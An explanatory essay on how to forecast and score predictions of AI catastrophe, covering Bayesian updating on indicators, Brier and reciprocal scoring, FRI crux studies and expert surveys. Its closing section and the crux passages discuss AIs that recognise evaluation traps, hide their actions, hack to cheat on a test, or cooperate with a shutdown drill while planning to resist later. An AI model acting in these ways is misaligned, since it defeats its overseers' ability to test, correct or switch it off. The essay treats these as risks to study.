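Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that events are following a story like the race ending. She expects an indicator to appear with probability 0.9 if they are and 0.6 if they aren't. Out of 1,000 futures, 100 follow the story, and 90 of those show the indicator. Of the other 900, 540 also show it. So if the indicator appears, she should raise her estimate to 90/630, or about 14%.

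Now suppose she expects a different indicator with probability 0.9 if the story holds but only 0.3 if it doesn't. Only 270 of the other futures show it, so her estimate should rise to 90/360, or 25%. The table adds a weaker indicator and shows how her estimate changes when each one fails to appear. All the probabilities are invented.

| Indicator | Expected if the story holds | Expected if it doesn't | New estimate if it appears | New estimate if it doesn't |
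|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue reaches the story's figure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% | 7% |
| Moderate indicator | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Strong indicator | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 2% |

If either of the last two indicators fails to appear, her estimate should fall more than one might expect, because the scenario almost requires them. Anyone who reports that an indicator has appeared should therefore be just as ready to report that one hasn't. The possible changes in her estimate should also average to zero, because if she expects next year's news to raise it on average, she should raise it now. The strong indicator, for example, has a 36% chance of appearing and raising her estimate to 25%, and a 64% chance of not appearing and lowering it to about 2%, which averages to her current 10%.

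Revenue barely changes the estimate because it shows that AI products are popular, which both sides expect. A company can earn $55 billion a year from software that has no goals of its own. Revenue would change the estimate more if it were so high that only an AI replacing much of the workforce could earn it.

A forecaster can also easily count the same success several times. If five indicators like revenue all came true and were independent, the estimate would rise from 10% to 18%. But revenue, valuations and spending on chips tend to rise together in a boom, whether or not the boom ends in catastrophe. Once one has risen, the others add little evidence, so the estimate should be closer to 11%.

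An early success can also raise the probability of the ending only so far. Suppose automated AI research has a 50% chance of happening, and the rest of the ending has a 2% chance if it does, for an overall probability of 1%. Even if revenue somehow made automated research certain, the probability of the ending would rise only to 2%. The early links may also remain uncertain. AI Futures Project expects that by the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether the jump to superintelligence will begin in 2027.

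### Keeping score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a believer says there is an 80% chance that factories will make a million general-purpose robots a month by the end of 2028, and a sceptic says 10%. If the factories don't reach that rate, the believer scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the sceptic scores 0.1² = 0.01. If they do, the believer scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the sceptic scores 0.9² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

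One result can be luck, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. Splitting a scenario into links helps with this, since eight forecasts give more information than one. Over the long run, forecasters get the best score by stating what they believe.

The score can't show who forecast extinction better, because it can only be calculated if people survive. In that case, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. The more optimistic forecaster always gets the better score, even if 10% was the better estimate.

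*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a method called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. Forecasters can get a score within weeks, even on a question about 2100, and to score well they have to work out what other careful people will conclude. But because the method rewards agreement, forecasters who share a blind spot about AI can all score well and still be wrong.

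### Which questions would change people's minds?

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find the best indicators of AI catastrophe. The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of prediction. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with the new probability after each one.

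The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. This tests for lost control far better than asking whether AI will "have too much power".

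They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction. The value of a question depends on both. A robot army would change most people's minds, but the question isn't very informative if almost nobody expects one. Here are some of the results, as a percentage of the uncertainty about extinction that each answer would remove on average:

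| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI takes away people's access to voting, money or other basics, as above | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technology behind modern AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
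| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

For events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but the popular ones were barely informative. Even the best question in the table would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. Its answer would also come only after AI had killed a great many people, so it would be much more useful for settling an argument than as a warning.

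Revenue scored higher than its reputation would suggest, although 1.68% is still very little. The ranking could easily change with more people, because it is based on eight forecasters who were mostly sceptical about AI risk and made some of their estimates in a minute or less. The researchers published several of the questions, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question together with four of the indicators.

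Even precise rules leave room for argument. The question about a power-seeking AI lists hacking among the behaviours that could count, so the Hugging Face incident might qualify. A judge would have to decide whether hacking to cheat on a test is seeking power, and whether stopping a test counts as disabling an AI. The rules also set a minimum cost of $5 million, which could decide the answer.

FRI's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, 9 of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. They were looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

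The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The groups were hard to reconcile partly because FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't show that nobody can be persuaded.

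The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and tested 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. This supports treating a scenario's correct early predictions about revenue as poor evidence about its ending, though the other study ranked revenue higher.

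The sceptics couldn't expect to change their minds by much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think she is more than 10% likely to raise that estimate to 1% later, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. So a sceptic isn't necessarily being stubborn when she says that no likely event would greatly alarm her.

The two groups also found different questions informative. Worried participants mostly chose questions about whether researchers could make AI safe, while sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would affect their views, so the Hugging Face incident is more relevant to them than another scenario would be.

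Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one crux at a time, so their results don't show how worried people would be if several came true together, as they do in a scenario. A sceptic who is little worried by automated coding, government deference or a robot economy alone might be very alarmed by all three. The study also asked about catastrophe by 2100, which makes each crux look weaker than it would for *AI 2027*. If nobody has automated coding by 2030, the *AI 2027* scenario has failed, but some other catastrophe could still happen in the remaining 70 years.

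### A million deaths or $100 billion

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave estimates, saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would have catastrophic results by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The 12% figure in Axios applies if companies and governments take some practical precautions.

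A million deaths or $100 billion in damage counted as catastrophic, but so did harm that is hard to measure, on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. So three very different events could each make the same forecast come true:

- a plague that kills two million people
- a software failure that costs $150 billion and kills nobody
- a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent

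Only the plague would be a mass-casualty event, and it would be far smaller than the ending of *AI 2027*. Killing half of humanity would cause over 4,000 times as many deaths as the survey's threshold. The experts also gave more than a 10% chance, even with precautions, to catastrophic results from environmental harm and from inequality and unemployment, so they clearly weren't thinking only about weapons.

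Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the scale could push some risks above or below 10%. A broad scale makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare 24 risks.

Here is how some other researchers have defined the disaster:

| What counts | By when | Who answered | Probability |
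|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 272 experts, on dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | FRI's worried group and sceptics | 32% and 1% |
| Extinction, or a collapse that lasts at least a million years | 2100 | The same two groups | 20% and 0.12% |
| Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | No date | 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

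Different people answered most of these questions, so the differences in their answers aren't all due to wording. In the study that supplied the middle two rows, the sceptics rated the deaths of most people about eight times as likely as extinction or permanent collapse. The difference was much smaller for the worried group. The last row, which Kestin and Soares report, shows how much the choice of average matters when a minority gives very high answers.

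The second row is the best match for a mass-casualty ending because it counts only deaths and people could check the answer within a few years. Confirming a collapse of the kind in the third row would take a million years. A good forecast would also define what it means for AI to cause the deaths. A loose definition would cover both a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help and an AI that attacks on its own, which are different scenarios.

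### Which links can nobody test in advance?

Nobody can find out beforehand whether an AI that has always behaved well would attack once it was certain to win. Researchers can set traps that can expose misbehaviour, for example by letting an AI believe that nobody is watching. But an AI that behaves well in a trap may be trustworthy or may have recognised the trap, as the AIs in *AI 2027* can by April 2027.

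The same is true of what a superintelligence would want. Experiments on present systems can show that training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended, but neither the system in the story nor its designers, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, exist yet.

Researchers can study the defences against a weapon that might kill most of humanity, but nobody should test the weapon itself. For example, they can measure how well buildings filter air or how quickly doctors would notice an unfamiliar disease. Good results would suggest that the attack in the scenario is less likely to succeed, though they couldn't rule out a different attack.

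Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Control of physical systems and the ability to operate without people are the easiest to observe, because robots, power stations and mines are large and inspectors can visit them. The other two, the goal of killing everyone and success at hiding its actions, may go undetected until the end.

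A government could partly test whether people could still switch the AI off by holding a drill in which a leading company shuts down its most capable AI for a day. Inspectors would record how long the shutdown takes and which services stop working. An AI that planned to resist later might cooperate with the drill, so success wouldn't prove that people were safely in control. A failed drill would be much more informative, as would a refusal to hold one because too many government offices couldn't manage a day without the AI.
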